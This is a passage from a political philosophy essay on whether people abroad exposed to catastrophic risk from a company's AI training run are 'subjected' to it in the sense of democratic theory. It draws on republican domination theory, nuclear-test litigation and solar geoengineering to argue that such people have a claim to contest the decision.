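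A defender of the legal reading could say that the company has a special complaint because strangers are telling it what to do. But the complaint is weak, because the company can stop selling in Europe, and the duties that depend on selling there would no longer apply. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so how far the Act covers the training run is arguable. James's rule that a state owes a vote only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to it would probably exclude the company. That would remove half of the oddity, but it would not make the woman a subject.

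The Act does little for her in other ways. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". A measure that prevents a worldwide catastrophe would save Kenyans too, but the EU does not require companies to consider them.

### Does permission put her under the law?

The best defense of the legal reading is that the law already governs the woman, even though it gives her no orders. Suppose that US law allows the training run, and that Congress bars foreigners from suing over the danger. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that a legal permission is a relation between two parties. If the company is free, as against her, to run the risk, then she has no right under US law to have it refrain. Because of the bar on lawsuits, she can't challenge this in a US court. If she flew to California and tried to unplug the computers,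 the police would arrest her. So the United States has decided, without asking her, that she must put up with the danger.

Beckman quotes a remark by Raz that seems to support this argument: a norm regulates an action even if it only permits that action. The state has decided between the company's wish to train a model and the woman's wish to be safe, so it has not stayed out of the matter.

But states permit almost everything they do not forbid. California lets a man paint his house green, and the woman in Nairobi has no legal right to stop him. By Hohfeld's reasoning, that permission fixes her legal position too, as does every other permission in every country. If that made her a subject of California, everyone would be a subject of every state. Andrić's answer to Goodin would then no longer work, because a state can choose not to make laws for foreigners, but it must either forbid or permit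 what its own residents do.

One can narrow the argument to states that take away a claim people would otherwise have. California took nothing from the woman when it let the man paint his house. But suppose Americans can sue over the danger from the run, and Congress passes a law that stops foreigners from doing so. That law is about foreigners, changes their legal rights and makes them worse off. I think a defender of the legal reading should admit that the law makes the woman a subject of the United States.

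Even then, she is subject only to the law that closed the courts, so her claim is to a say in that law, not in the run. Congress could end her subjection by letting her sue, and if she lost, the company could still go ahead with the same run at the same odds of catastrophe. The lawsuit would also have to be able to stop the run beforehand, since compensation would be no use to her if the run killed her. So the argument from permission gives her a good claim to *contestation*, an effective way to challenge the decision and have it changed, but not to a vote on it.

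Even Goodin, who is willing to give foreigners votes, doesn't use this argument. In the chapter that Fung and Gray published, he describes states as "essential facilitators" of what private companies do across borders. He concludes that such states *affect* people abroad, and applies the all-subjected principle only to laws that purport to bind them.

Kenya could also give the woman the right that the United States denies her. Its parliament could make it unlawful to expose Kenyans to such a risk, and a court in Nairobi could order the company to stop. On Beckman's view, Kenyan institutions determine her legal position while she is in Kenya. She would then have the right but lack the power to enforce it, and she would be in just as much danger, because the company has its computers in California and can ignore the order.

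### Power, authority and the difference between them

Some later versions of the all-subjected principle refer to power instead of law. Andrić quotes Abizadeh's 2012 formula, which would include in the demos "all those subjected to the exercise of political power". It mentions neither legal duties nor threats. Read literally, it could cover anyone at the mercy of a foreign decision, if the power behind that decision is political.

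Abizadeh probably means something narrower. As Inoue explains the argument, the exercise of power must be justified to people because legal restrictions and requirements are coercive. The power reading doesn't require coercion, which is why it might include the woman in Nairobi.

Beckman's theory is partly about facts too. He argues that people are subject to bodies with *de facto authority*, a term he takes from Raz. A body has this authority when it claims a legitimate right to tell people what to do and enough people believe the claim, whether or not it is true. A state, a church and a chess club can all have it.

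De facto authority requires both a claim to authority and people who heed it. If a shopkeeper mistakes a customer for an inspector and promises to open on Sundays, the customer has no authority over him, because she never claimed any. An employer whose staff all ignore her claims to authority doesn't have it either. But once a body has de facto authority, its subjects include everyone it claims the right to direct, even those who reject the claim, as anarchists reject the state's.

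This theory handles Lazyland well, because Bureaucracia claims no right to direct the Lazylanders. On this theory, as on the power reading, a body can rule people without moral legitimacy, but a rule in a statute book isn't enough, since a body that nobody heeds has no de facto authority.

Beckman rejects a pure power reading because he thinks power never makes anyone a subject without a claim to authority and some acceptance of that claim. Bank robbers may control everyone in the building, but they don't claim a right to be obeyed. Beckman applies the same reasoning to the Generalgouvernement, the regime that Nazi Germany set up in occupied Poland in 1939. It ruled by decree, set out to exterminate part of the population and exploited the rest. He argues that officials with such aims could not claim moral authority, and that few if any residents accepted the regime's authority. On his view,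 the Poles were therefore not its subjects in the sense relevant to the all-subjected principle, which gave them no claim to be included.

On the power reading, by contrast, people under that regime are among the clearest examples of subjects. Beckman answers the obvious objection by saying that there are powerful reasons to replace a tyranny and make its successor democratic, but that a principle about who should take part in a democratic association can't supply them. This reply is consistent, but it means that Beckman's principle may not cover the people with the strongest complaint about being ruled without a say.

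It doesn't help the woman in Nairobi either, because the company claims no right to direct her and she doesn't think it has one. Beckman calls a decision, such as getting a haircut or eating a snack, *private* if it is not meant to regulate anyone except the decider, even if it affects other people. Starting a dangerous training run would be private in the same sense with respect to outsiders. The definition works well for haircuts, but less well for a decision that could kill people.

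Beckman would probably deny that the Californian company is a subject of the EU as well. He discusses BNP Paribas, a French bank that US courts ordered to pay billions of dollars for breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank paid, but Beckman says that this doesn't show it was subject to US authority. It had business in the United States to protect and assets there that the government could freeze. Nor was US authority exclusive, since in 1996 the EU had forbidden its courts to give effect to US claims of this kind. By the same reasoning, a company with no presence in Europe follows the AI Act because it wants European customers. (If it has a subsidiary in Dublin, the subsidiary presumably is a subject.)

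This removes the odd result, because neither the company nor the woman counts as a subject. But a defender of the power reading can fairly reply that a bank facing the loss of its American business had little choice. Many taxpayers also pay because of what would happen if they didn't.

### Interest rates and the reach of power

If power alone can make people subjects, far too many people could count as subjects. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the American economy, but its decisions affect people all over the world. When it raises rates, investors tend to move money into dollars, other currencies fall, and foreigners who have borrowed in dollars find their debts harder to repay.

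Suppose a Kenyan importer owes $100,000 at a variable rate of 5%, and a dollar costs 130 shillings. She pays 650,000 shillings a year in interest. If the Federal Reserve raises rates, and as a result her rate goes up to 8% and the dollar to 143 shillings, she pays 1,144,000, which is 76% more. She might lose her business, and her employees their jobs. Yet it seems wrong to say that the Federal Reserve rules Kenya. Similarly, Beckman argues that when a country's safety laws raise the price of its exports, foreign customers pay more but don't become subjects of that country.

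The power reading needs a condition that excludes the central bank but not the AI company. Intention can't be that condition, because neither is trying to do anything to Kenyans. The size of the stakes isn't enough by itself either. The run in the earlier example gave each person a one in 10,000 chance of death, but a rise in interest rates is much more likely to change a Kenyan's life, and a bad enough recession in a poor country can also kill people.

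A more useful difference is that the Federal Reserve can't avoid affecting Kenyans, since any rate it sets, including the present one, will help some of them and hurt others. The company can avoid affecting them by not starting the run. But affecting people by choice is not enough to make someone their ruler. A government can also choose whether to impose a tariff on coffee, and imposing one doesn't make Kenyan farmers its subjects.

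The argument depends mostly on what counts as "decisive". Another country's interest rates and tariffs affect people in Nairobi through the choices of investors, banks, employers and Kenya's own government, which can support the currency or help people who lose their jobs. Kenyans have a vote on at least some of those choices. If a company loses control of an AI system that then kills people everywhere, people in Kenya may have no chance to limit the harm, and the company's decision would have determined whether they faced that danger at all.

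This excludes most economic policy, but it fits misuse less well than the other kind of AI catastrophe. Misuse requires somebody else to decide to make a weapon with the model, and governments may be able to catch that person first. The company's power over the woman in Nairobi is therefore less decisive, though she may be no safer.

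## Driverless-car trials and risk as domination

In 2017 Waymo, the driverless-car company spun out of Google, started testing its vans in Chandler, a city near Phoenix (Safe Home Alabama, *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*). Some residents who hated the trial slashed tyres, threw rocks and pointed guns at the vehicles, and police recorded 21 incidents in two years, according to Cuthbertson (2018). Erik and Elizabeth O'Polka turned against Waymo after a van nearly hit their ten-year-old son, who was playing in a cul-de-sac. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Elizabeth O'Polka complained (Quartz, *I don’t want to be their real-world mistake*).

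The van missed the boy, so the complaint can't be about an injury. (In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe, after which Uber halted its testing, the Miami Herald reported.) Waymo gave the O'Polkas no orders and made no threats, so it did not rule them on the legal or the coercive reading of subjection. It bothered them that a company could decide how safe their street was without asking them. The woman in Nairobi could make the same complaint about the training run.

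### The kind master

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that complaints like the O'Polkas' are about freedom as understood in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. Republicans say this slave is unfree because his master could change his mind at any time, although he would count as free if freedom were just the absence of interference.

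In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination in terms of interference. Another agent *interferes* with a person's choice by removing one of her options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The agent *dominates* her in that choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes.

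Maheshwari and Nyholm take two conditions from Pettit's earlier work. An agent can interfere *at will* if it can do so whenever it pleases, without independent justification. It can interfere *with impunity* if it faces no significant penalty and need not justify itself to anyone. Republicans call such power *arbitrary*, meaning unchecked, not random or unreasonable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination. On this view, a master who promises to be gentle still dominates. By the same reasoning, an AI company's voluntary safety policy may make outsiders safer without making them freer, as long as the company can drop it.

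### When a risk dominates

Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood that something bad will happen to somebody else. They argue that this dominates a person when it makes her safety depend on the will of whoever imposes the risk, or when it involves arbitrary power over which safe options she has. In their other main example, from San Francisco in March 2020, contractors had their janitors clean offices without telling them that people with the coronavirus had been there.

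Such cases have three features. There is a *power difference*, since a janitor can't expose her employer to the virus in return without serious consequences, such as losing her job. There is *dependency*, since whether she catches it depends heavily on what her employer does, and leaving would be expensive. (A swimmer also depends on her coach, but she can find another one.) And there is *arbitrariness*. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that companies had moved their tests to Chandler from states like California to escape stricter rules, and that no law required anybody to consult the residents. All three features come in degrees. Maheshwari and Nyholm don't insist on unequal power, since two drunk drivers who endanger each other can also dominate each other.

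The account explains why a *pure risk*, a risk that never turns into harm, can still wrong someone. Waymo had the same power over the street whether or not its van hit the boy. Domination also doesn't require repeated use of power. A gunman who says "your money or your life" dominates a passer-by even if the encounter lasts only a few minutes, although Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that some single episodes are too slight to count.

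The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke disagrees about the gunman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He briefly has the upper hand, but the law and customs of his society still treat him as property, so he is surely the dominated party. The example shows that slavery is worse than being robbed, but it doesn't show that a person facing a gun is free. In any case, a company that trains one powerful model after another isn't just exploiting a single lucky opportunity.

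Other philosophers had tried to explain what is wrong with pure risks, often with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun doesn't go off and the friend never finds out. As Maheshwari and Nyholm describe the debate, Aaron James (not the James who wrote about borders) thinks the friend has an interest in controlling his own exposure to such risks. Rahul Kumar says that a drunk driver takes other people's lives in his hands, and so breaks an expectation they are entitled to have of anyone on the road. Maria Paola Ferretti thinks a risk wrongs people by leaving them with fewer options. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that Ferretti counts options but overlooks that somebody has taken control of them, and that James and Kumar notice the control but don't fully explain what is wrong with it.

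John Oberdiek comes closest to the republican view. He compares imposing a risk to laying a death trap in someone's path, which takes away a safe option even if she never steps in it. He argues that whoever does this claims authority over her life. If so, perhaps the company claims authority over the woman in Nairobi, because by starting the run it acts as if it were entitled to risk her life. Still, this is not the claim to direct people that the legal reading requires.

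Maheshwari and Nyholm have a different worry about Oberdiek, who describes people acting on a *mistaken* belief that they have authority over someone else's life. The janitors' employers made no such mistake. Their position really did give them power over the janitors' safety, and the trouble was that they had this power with nobody checking it.

### Frisbees and traffic

If imposing a risk on people without asking them is domination, almost everyone dominates someone. Someone throwing a frisbee in the park might hit a stranger, and every driver endangers pedestrians. If people needed consent from everyone they put at risk, they could do almost nothing, which philosophers call the *paralysis problem*.

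Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that everyday risks may involve some domination, but other considerations, such as the benefits of driving, often outweigh it. This answer relies too heavily on the benefits. People expect driverless cars to prevent a great many road deaths, and if that benefit is large enough, the O'Polkas have no complaint either. Maheshwari and Nyholm deny that the benefits outweigh the domination in Chandler, but say little about how to weigh the two.

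Their three features suggest a better answer. Most people who are at risk from drivers also drive or ride in cars. Drivers need a licence, must obey traffic laws and can be held liable for accidents, and most of the people they endanger can vote for the people who make those laws. A driver's power over a pedestrian is therefore far from arbitrary.

The frisbee is different because it is nearly harmless, and Pettit doesn't think people need protection from every trivial interference. He thinks they need enough security in their *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in their society, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test.

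International risks can pass similar tests. A foreign airliner that lands in Nairobi endangers the people under its flight path, but the Kenyan government can inspect it, set conditions for it or refuse to let it in. Kenya has none of these powers over a data centre in California.

### How much power the company has over her

The company clearly has more power than the woman in Nairobi, because it can expose her to a catastrophe and she can do nothing comparable in return. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the company's own staff would die too, but this doesn't give her any power over them, just as a drunk driver who may die in the crash he causes doesn't give his victims any power over him.

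Her dependence on the company is harder to specify. The janitors get their income from their employers, but she doesn't get hers from the company and may never have heard of it. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, argued in his earlier work that domination requires a social relationship, in which people take account of what the others are likely to do. Bryan, in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, replies that such attentiveness often accompanies domination but isn't essential to it. Pettit also thinks that an agent can dominate people who don't know it. This seems right, because the sleeping man in the roulette example is completely at his friend's mercy.

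The woman in Nairobi lacks one symptom of domination, though, which is a reason to please those with power over her. Slaves learn to please their masters, and Maheshwari and Nyholm expect people at risk to do something similar, or to take burdensome precautions. She has reason to fear the company but none to flatter it, because it wouldn't notice, so she fails the eyeball test on fear but not on deference.

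Many people are in her position. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. So the people most vulnerable to these risks depend on others to reduce them.

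The company's best defense is to argue that its power isn't arbitrary. The European Commission can fine it over models it sells in the EU, and the US government could probably stop the run. Whether these checks make its power less arbitrary depends on who has to do the checking. In his earlier work, Lovett argued that reliable, publicly known rules reduce domination even if the people they protect had no part in making them. On this view, the AI Act may already reduce the woman's domination a little.

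The trouble with this view is that the powerful can write the rules for their own benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Lovett accepted that if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, even apartheid might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppression. Pettit now prefers to describe dominating power as *uncontrolled*, meaning not controlled by the people subject to it. On his view, rules from Brussels or Washington might protect the woman from the company, but she would then depend on governments she doesn't control.

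### Nobody wants the catastrophe

A company that lost control of its AI system would hurt people by accident, unlike a master or a mugger, who can hurt them on purpose. Republicans don't usually count accidents as a loss of freedom. Bryan says that only interference from intentional action threatens freedom, which rules out earthquakes, and Pettit requires interference to be knowing. So a catastrophe that nobody intended may not be interference by the company.

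But the company does choose to take the *risk* of a catastrophe. If it knows the run is dangerous, it knowingly raises the probability of the woman's death. Pettit counts making a bad outcome more likely as a way to replace an option with a worse one. Maheshwari and Nyholm state that people can exercise dominating power negligently or recklessly, and they call Waymo's treatment of the O'Polkas negligent. Pettit includes "negligent indifference" to other people's interests among the dangers the law should protect people from.

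This answers the objection but limits the complaint. A master can have his slave whipped whenever he likes, but the company can't cause a loss of control whenever it likes, because if it could, it would still be in control. It can endanger the woman at will but not kill her at will, so how seriously it dominates her depends on how dangerous the run is.

Pettit's wording creates another difficulty, because he describes *choosing* the altered option as raising the probability of a cost. That fits Chandler, where Waymo made it more dangerous to play in the street but presumably not to stay indoors. A worldwide catastrophe would reach the woman whether she went to work or stayed at home, so nothing she chooses makes it more likely. It makes more sense to compare each option with what it would have been without the risk, as Maheshwari and Nyholm do when they say that Waymo replaced a safe walk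 in the neighbourhood with a riskier one. If we compared her options only with each other, the company wouldn't seem to interfere with her choices, because it makes them all worse by the same amount. People could then avoid interfering with others by endangering them more thoroughly. For example, if Waymo's vans were equally likely to crash into houses, Waymo would no longer interfere with anyone's choice between going out and staying in.

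Pettit also thinks that an agent must know about its power to dominate anyone. A developer who sincerely did not know that its system could be dangerous would therefore dominate no one, which gives developers a perverse incentive not to investigate the risks. In practice, few could claim ignorance, because the AI Act requires risk assessments. A company that deliberately avoids investigating also already suspects that its system may be dangerous.

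### The general with the missiles

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that republicans worry too much about improbable threats. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who secretly kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby but never used them. Gaus accepted that this made him a little less secure than he had thought. But he found it absurd to say, as Pettit's view implies, that the general also made him less free and that his freedom increased when the general gave up the missiles.

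Bryan accepts the conclusion, because only the general's own disposition kept him from launching, which gave him arbitrary power over everyone in range. Bryan suggests using such distant threats to diagnose which institutions are missing. In this case they include monitoring of old weapons, enforcement of the law and international cooperation.

When Gaus calls the threat improbable, he means that the general is unlikely to launch. A training run can be improbable as a threat in another way. Let *a* be the chance that the powerful party decides to act, and *b* the chance that a given person dies if it does. The person's chance of death from that party is then

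*a* × *b*

Suppose that, for someone in the city the general would target, *a* is one in ten million and *b* is close to one. For the woman in Nairobi, *a* is close to one, since training models is the company's business, and *b* is one in 10,000, using the earlier odds. She is in about a thousand times as much danger as the person in the city.

Republicans have good reason to disregard *a*, because it depends on what someone else decides and they think free people shouldn't have to rely on another's goodwill. They have no such reason to disregard *b*, which depends on how the system behaves. If *b* fell to one in a trillion, the woman would have little more to complain about than a stranger near a frisbee, even though the company would still decide alone.

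Gaus's objection therefore does little to weaken her argument, because the company, unlike the general, acts. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* didn't think AI catastrophes were remote possibilities either. They judged all 24 risks more than 5% likely to lead to catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations, though some of these risks, such as unemployment, may kill nobody abroad.

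Bryan's reply has a problem, however. He also accepts that OPEC, the group of oil-producing countries, threatens people's freedom all over the world because it could raise prices dramatically, and he says something similar about Google. If domination is everywhere, it stops being a serious complaint, a worry philosophers call *cheap domination*. The woman in Nairobi can answer that her life is at stake, not the price of petrol. But if OPEC dominates her too, domination can't be enough by itself to entitle her to a vote.

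### Freedom or rank

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. Pettit reads Kolodny's 2023 book as arguing that people object mainly to *subordination*, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On this view, subordination requires a genuine relationship between individual people, and the person underneath must notice the difference in power. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state or a company.

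On this view, the company doesn't subordinate the woman in Nairobi. Its executives might, since Kolodny says officials can subordinate citizens even though the state can't. But the executives have no relationship with her, and she may not know they exist.

Kolodny also argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, nobody can escape it, because other people could always band together against you. Pettit replies that only an existing agent can dominate you, and a group that might form is not yet an agent. On his view, possible future agents are a concern only to the extent that they are likely to appear. A company that already has the chips and staff for a dangerous run can therefore dominate the woman now, but a start-up that might acquire them in ten years can't.

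Pettit points out that, on Kolodny's account, the weaker party could end her subordination by refusing to submit. Refusing might help in an office or a marriage, but it wouldn't help the woman in Nairobi, because the company could still start the run. If she has a complaint about power, Pettit describes it better than Kolodny does.

Kolodny could reply that the woman's complaint is only about danger. Suppose two runs carry the same risk, but a company alone decides on one and an international body in which Kenya has a full part decides on the other. If only the danger matters, she has the same complaint about both. Most people would probably say she has less to complain about when Kenya takes part, and Pettit can explain why. Kolodny could also explain it by saying that executives who decide alone treat Kenyans as inferiors, but he would then have to give up the requirement of a genuine relationship.

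### A check on power or a place in the demos

The republican remedy for domination is to give the people subject to a power some control over it. Compensation is not enough, because a company can pay people for a risk and still dominate them. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a role in the decision, so that they can object, make proposals and hold those who impose the risk to account. They do not say what the procedure would look like.

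Pettit has a fuller account of how control could work within a state. The law protects people from private power, and the people control the state that makes the law. They do this partly by electing its legislators and partly by contesting its decisions in the courts, in the media and in the streets. No system can please everyone, so Pettit proposes a *tough-luck test*. If the state decides to build a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think you were just unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on officials' hostility or indifference towards you.

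The O'Polkas might have had to accept the trial as tough luck if Arizona had approved it after a fair public debate, since they could at least vote there. The woman in Nairobi has no such reason to accept the training run. If US officials allowed it because they didn't care what happened to Kenyans, she couldn't vote them out. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, argues that national institutions will be largely powerless against the worst violations unless there are supranational ones as well.

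That would not be enough to place her in the demos for the run on the view of Iseult Honohan, a republican who defends a version of the all-subjected principle in Bauböck's *Democratic inclusion* (2018). Honohan thinks people belong in a demos because of their *continuing subjection to a political authority*. Over time, a common authority makes the people under it depend on one another in many ways, so that they share a future and need to govern themselves together. Tourists are also subject to the law, but they need protection rather than membership. Honohan says much the same of Germans under US occupation after the Second World War, who arguably needed protection and ways to contest decisions but not a place in the American demos. She thinks migration laws can dominate people who have good reasons to migrate. This entitles them at least to have their interests considered, and arguably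 to some protection and ways to contest decisions, but perhaps not to full membership.

The woman's exposure to AI risk is not temporary, so Honohan can't treat her like a tourist. But she is exposed to a continuing danger, not to a continuing authority that taxes her and makes the laws she lives under. She shares a grave risk with Californians but few of the other ties that Honohan has in mind. On the power reading, she may well be subject to the company, but Honohan's argument gives her no claim to vote in US elections.

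Honohan does allow that domination across borders may call for political institutions at a higher level. These could include a body that decides only on catastrophic risks and answers to everyone exposed to them. Until one exists, the woman's best republican claim is to contestation. This would have to mean a hearing before the run starts, in front of someone independent of the company who can stop the run. A personal veto would bring back the paralysis problem, because any of 8.3 billion people could stop a run by objecting. Her claim to a hearing comes from the company's power over her, so it doesn't depend on Congress having closed the courts to foreigners.

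## Nuclear tests, solar geoengineering and risks no one can leave

The philosopher David Hume thought it absurd to say that poor people consent to their government by staying in the country. In a 1748 essay, he compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and stays aboard only because he would drown if he left.

The woman in Nairobi is stuck in a similar way. If a training run could kill people everywhere, she can't move out of its reach, and if it goes wrong nobody can undo the result. A coffee tariff hurts a Kenyan farmer, but she may be able to plant something else, and a later government can repeal the tariff. Perhaps this is the difference between being ruled by a decision and only being affected by it. The argument would go as follows:

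1. A state rules its subjects, and merely affects everyone else, because its subjects can't leave at a bearable cost and can't opt out of the results of its decisions.
2. People exposed to a planetary risk can't leave or opt out either.
3. So whoever imposes a planetary risk rules the people exposed to it.

If this argument works, she is a subject even though nobody has given her an order, threatened her or passed a law about her. The second premise is true of a catastrophe that would reach everywhere, so the argument depends on whether the first is true.

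### Setting fire to the air

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, was about to explode one for the first time, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Its physicists had wondered whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the test as the one striking precedent for gambling with everything on the planet. Most of the physicists thought ignition was very unlikely, and three of them studied it more closely. Their report agreed, but ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

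The report is dated 1946, so nobody can have read this sentence in that form before the test, though Häggström writes as if the test went ahead in spite of it. The report still suggests that the physicists hadn't settled the matter in 1945, if they wanted more work on it a year after a test that left the atmosphere intact.

By the argument above, the people in charge of the Trinity nuclear test ruled the whole world that morning, because nobody could leave the atmosphere or restore it if it ignited. This conclusion is more plausible than it sounds, since a few people did decide in secret to expose everyone else to what they believed was a small risk of death.

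But ignition turned out to be physically impossible, so the Manhattan Project never had the power to burn the atmosphere, although its scientists couldn't be sure of that. Similarly, if the man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping friend had an empty gun without knowing it, he would still wrong his friend, but he would have no power to shoot him. If being ruled requires that someone actually has power over you, the project didn't rule the world in this respect. And if no training run could ever have caused a catastrophe, the company never ruled the woman in Nairobi either.

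This can't be a reason to refuse her a hearing, though, because the hearing has to take place before anyone knows. It is sensible to go by the evidence available at the time. If a stranger points a gun at someone, for example, she shouldn't have to prove that it is loaded.

Häggström sees a resemblance to Trinity in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model in 2023 after judging that it probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, though the company said it needed further research to characterise such risks fully.

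### Fall-out over Australia

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France never joined the treaty. According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), France held atmospheric tests in French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland.

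On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. Australia asked the court to declare that further atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific would break international law, and to order France not to hold any. *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Interim Protection* (1973) sets out Australia's legal claims. The most interesting one, which doesn't mention illness or damage, is that fall-out landing on Australian soil without Australia's consent impaired its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources".

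That is a complaint about who decides. Australia had allowed Britain to test atomic bombs on its territory in the 1950s, so it could hardly claim that it would never accept radiation from a test. (The Australian government had allowed this without asking the Aboriginal people who lived near the test sites, and they could have made the same complaint against it.)

France replied in a diplomatic note that reports by Australia's own radiation advisers from 1967 to 1972 had found no danger to health. It said that without proven damage there was no breach of international law, and it couldn't see what rule set a limit on fall-out. It also denied that the court could hear the case, because France had excluded disputes about national defence when it accepted the court's jurisdiction. France sent nobody to the hearings.

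On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice told France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that would drop fall-out on Australia until the court had decided the case. It did the same for New Zealand, as the overview in the court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* records. The judges thought it enough that the evidence didn't rule out irreparable damage, and did not find that the fall-out was harmful. France held another series of tests that July and August, and one more in the summer of 1974.

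In 1974 the French government announced that it would hold no more atmospheric tests after that year's series. On 20 December the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these public statements bound France, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). Since this gave Australia what it wanted, the court found nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. Fiji, which lies between Australia and Mururoa, had asked to join the case, but the court put off the request, which lapsed when the case ended.

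In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and two other judges denied that Australia's claim had lost its object. Garfield Barwick, the judge Australia had chosen for the case, complained in his own dissent (International Court of Justice, 1974) that the court had ended the case on a point it had never asked either side to argue.

Australians could not stop the fall-out from arriving, but France could choose whether to produce it. Australia wanted France to lose the power to decide this matter and didn't ask for a vote in France. Taking away that power is Miller's alternative to giving more people a vote. A right to keep others from deciding for you is still a right of self-government, so the case somewhat supports the idea that an inescapable risk can intrude on self-government.

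Kenya would find it harder to bring such a case over a training run. Australia had complained about fall-out on its own soil, but it had also claimed a right of all peoples to be free from atmospheric tests by any country. The court saw no need to protect this broader right while the case went on. A training run leaves nothing on Kenyan soil unless it goes wrong, so Kenya would have to rely on something like the broader right. It would also have to sue the United States, since only states can be parties before this court.

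### Someone else's thermostat

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Unlike a bomb test, which is over in seconds, it would expose the whole world to a decision that somebody has to keep making for decades. Häggström considers solar geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the ethics literature to releasing an AI more capable than people.

In the best-developed method, aircraft would release sulphur high in the atmosphere, where it forms tiny reflecting particles, as it did after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), this could begin to lower global temperatures within months. The cooling would be uneven, and rainfall would also change. For some regions, climate models differ on whether it would increase or decrease. Governments have twice proposed resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment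 Assembly, which adopted neither.

Fung and Gray recount that when the billionaire in Stephenson's novel starts to cool the planet, foreign governments respond with spies, and one sends soldiers as "climate peacekeepers". Cooling the planet would be much harder for a real billionaire. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) study a plan to make the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. A few companies and individuals might be able to afford the direct cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. But the plan needs a hundred or more specialised aircraft that don't exist yet, and the firms able to build them depend too heavily on their home governments to defy them. That leaves about ten states with the technical ability, of which only the United States and China could go ahead alone against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's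 *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

If China starts spraying, it has to keep going, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. If a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft after the full 1°C of cooling, much of the suppressed warming could return within about a decade. This is the "termination shock" of Stephenson's title. Horton and colleagues describe a change of 0.5°C per decade as more than twice the current rate of warming, so a full degree in a decade would be more than four times the current rate.

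A Kenyan who opposed the spraying at the start would have reason to fear that it might stop. Every year her country would depend on how much Beijing chose to spray and where, so Kenyan diplomats would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever made that choice. The woman in Nairobi has no such reason to please the AI company. Geoengineering by a single state therefore looks much more like rule than the AI risk does, even if that state never gives Kenya an order.

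Solar geoengineering looks like rule mostly because the operator stays in control and can adjust the result. The lack of exit can't be the whole explanation, because people can't leave a warming planet either. *Who May Geoengineer* argues that peoples who innocently suffer severe climate harm may have a special permission to use risky methods such as sulphur spraying. If Bangladesh did so, it would be protecting itself from one risk it can't leave by imposing another on Kenya, though in practice Bangladesh is not among the ten states that could. Smith says in a later paper, *Who May Geoengineer II*, that a legitimate global regime should ideally govern the technology, but thinks one is unlikely to develop.

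### Asteroids, commuters and footprints

The asteroid from the first section shows that people can be unable to escape a risk without being ruled. Suppose one country's space agency could deflect the asteroid and is free to choose whether to do so. People everywhere would then depend on its decision, and they could reasonably want the agency to answer to them, even though it did not cause the danger. Wanting this is reasonable because of the agency's discretion, which is the only thing added to the original case.

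Nor must someone be unable to leave in order to be ruled. A tourist is subject to the local police for two weeks and can fly home whenever she likes. Tourists may be a special case, since hardly anyone thinks they should vote, but a citizen of Luxembourg can also leave easily. She can move a few kilometres into France, keep her job and commute, as many thousands of people do. Luxembourg rules her until she moves, and she is surely entitled to vote there in the meantime. The first premise is therefore false as a general account of what makes someone a subject.

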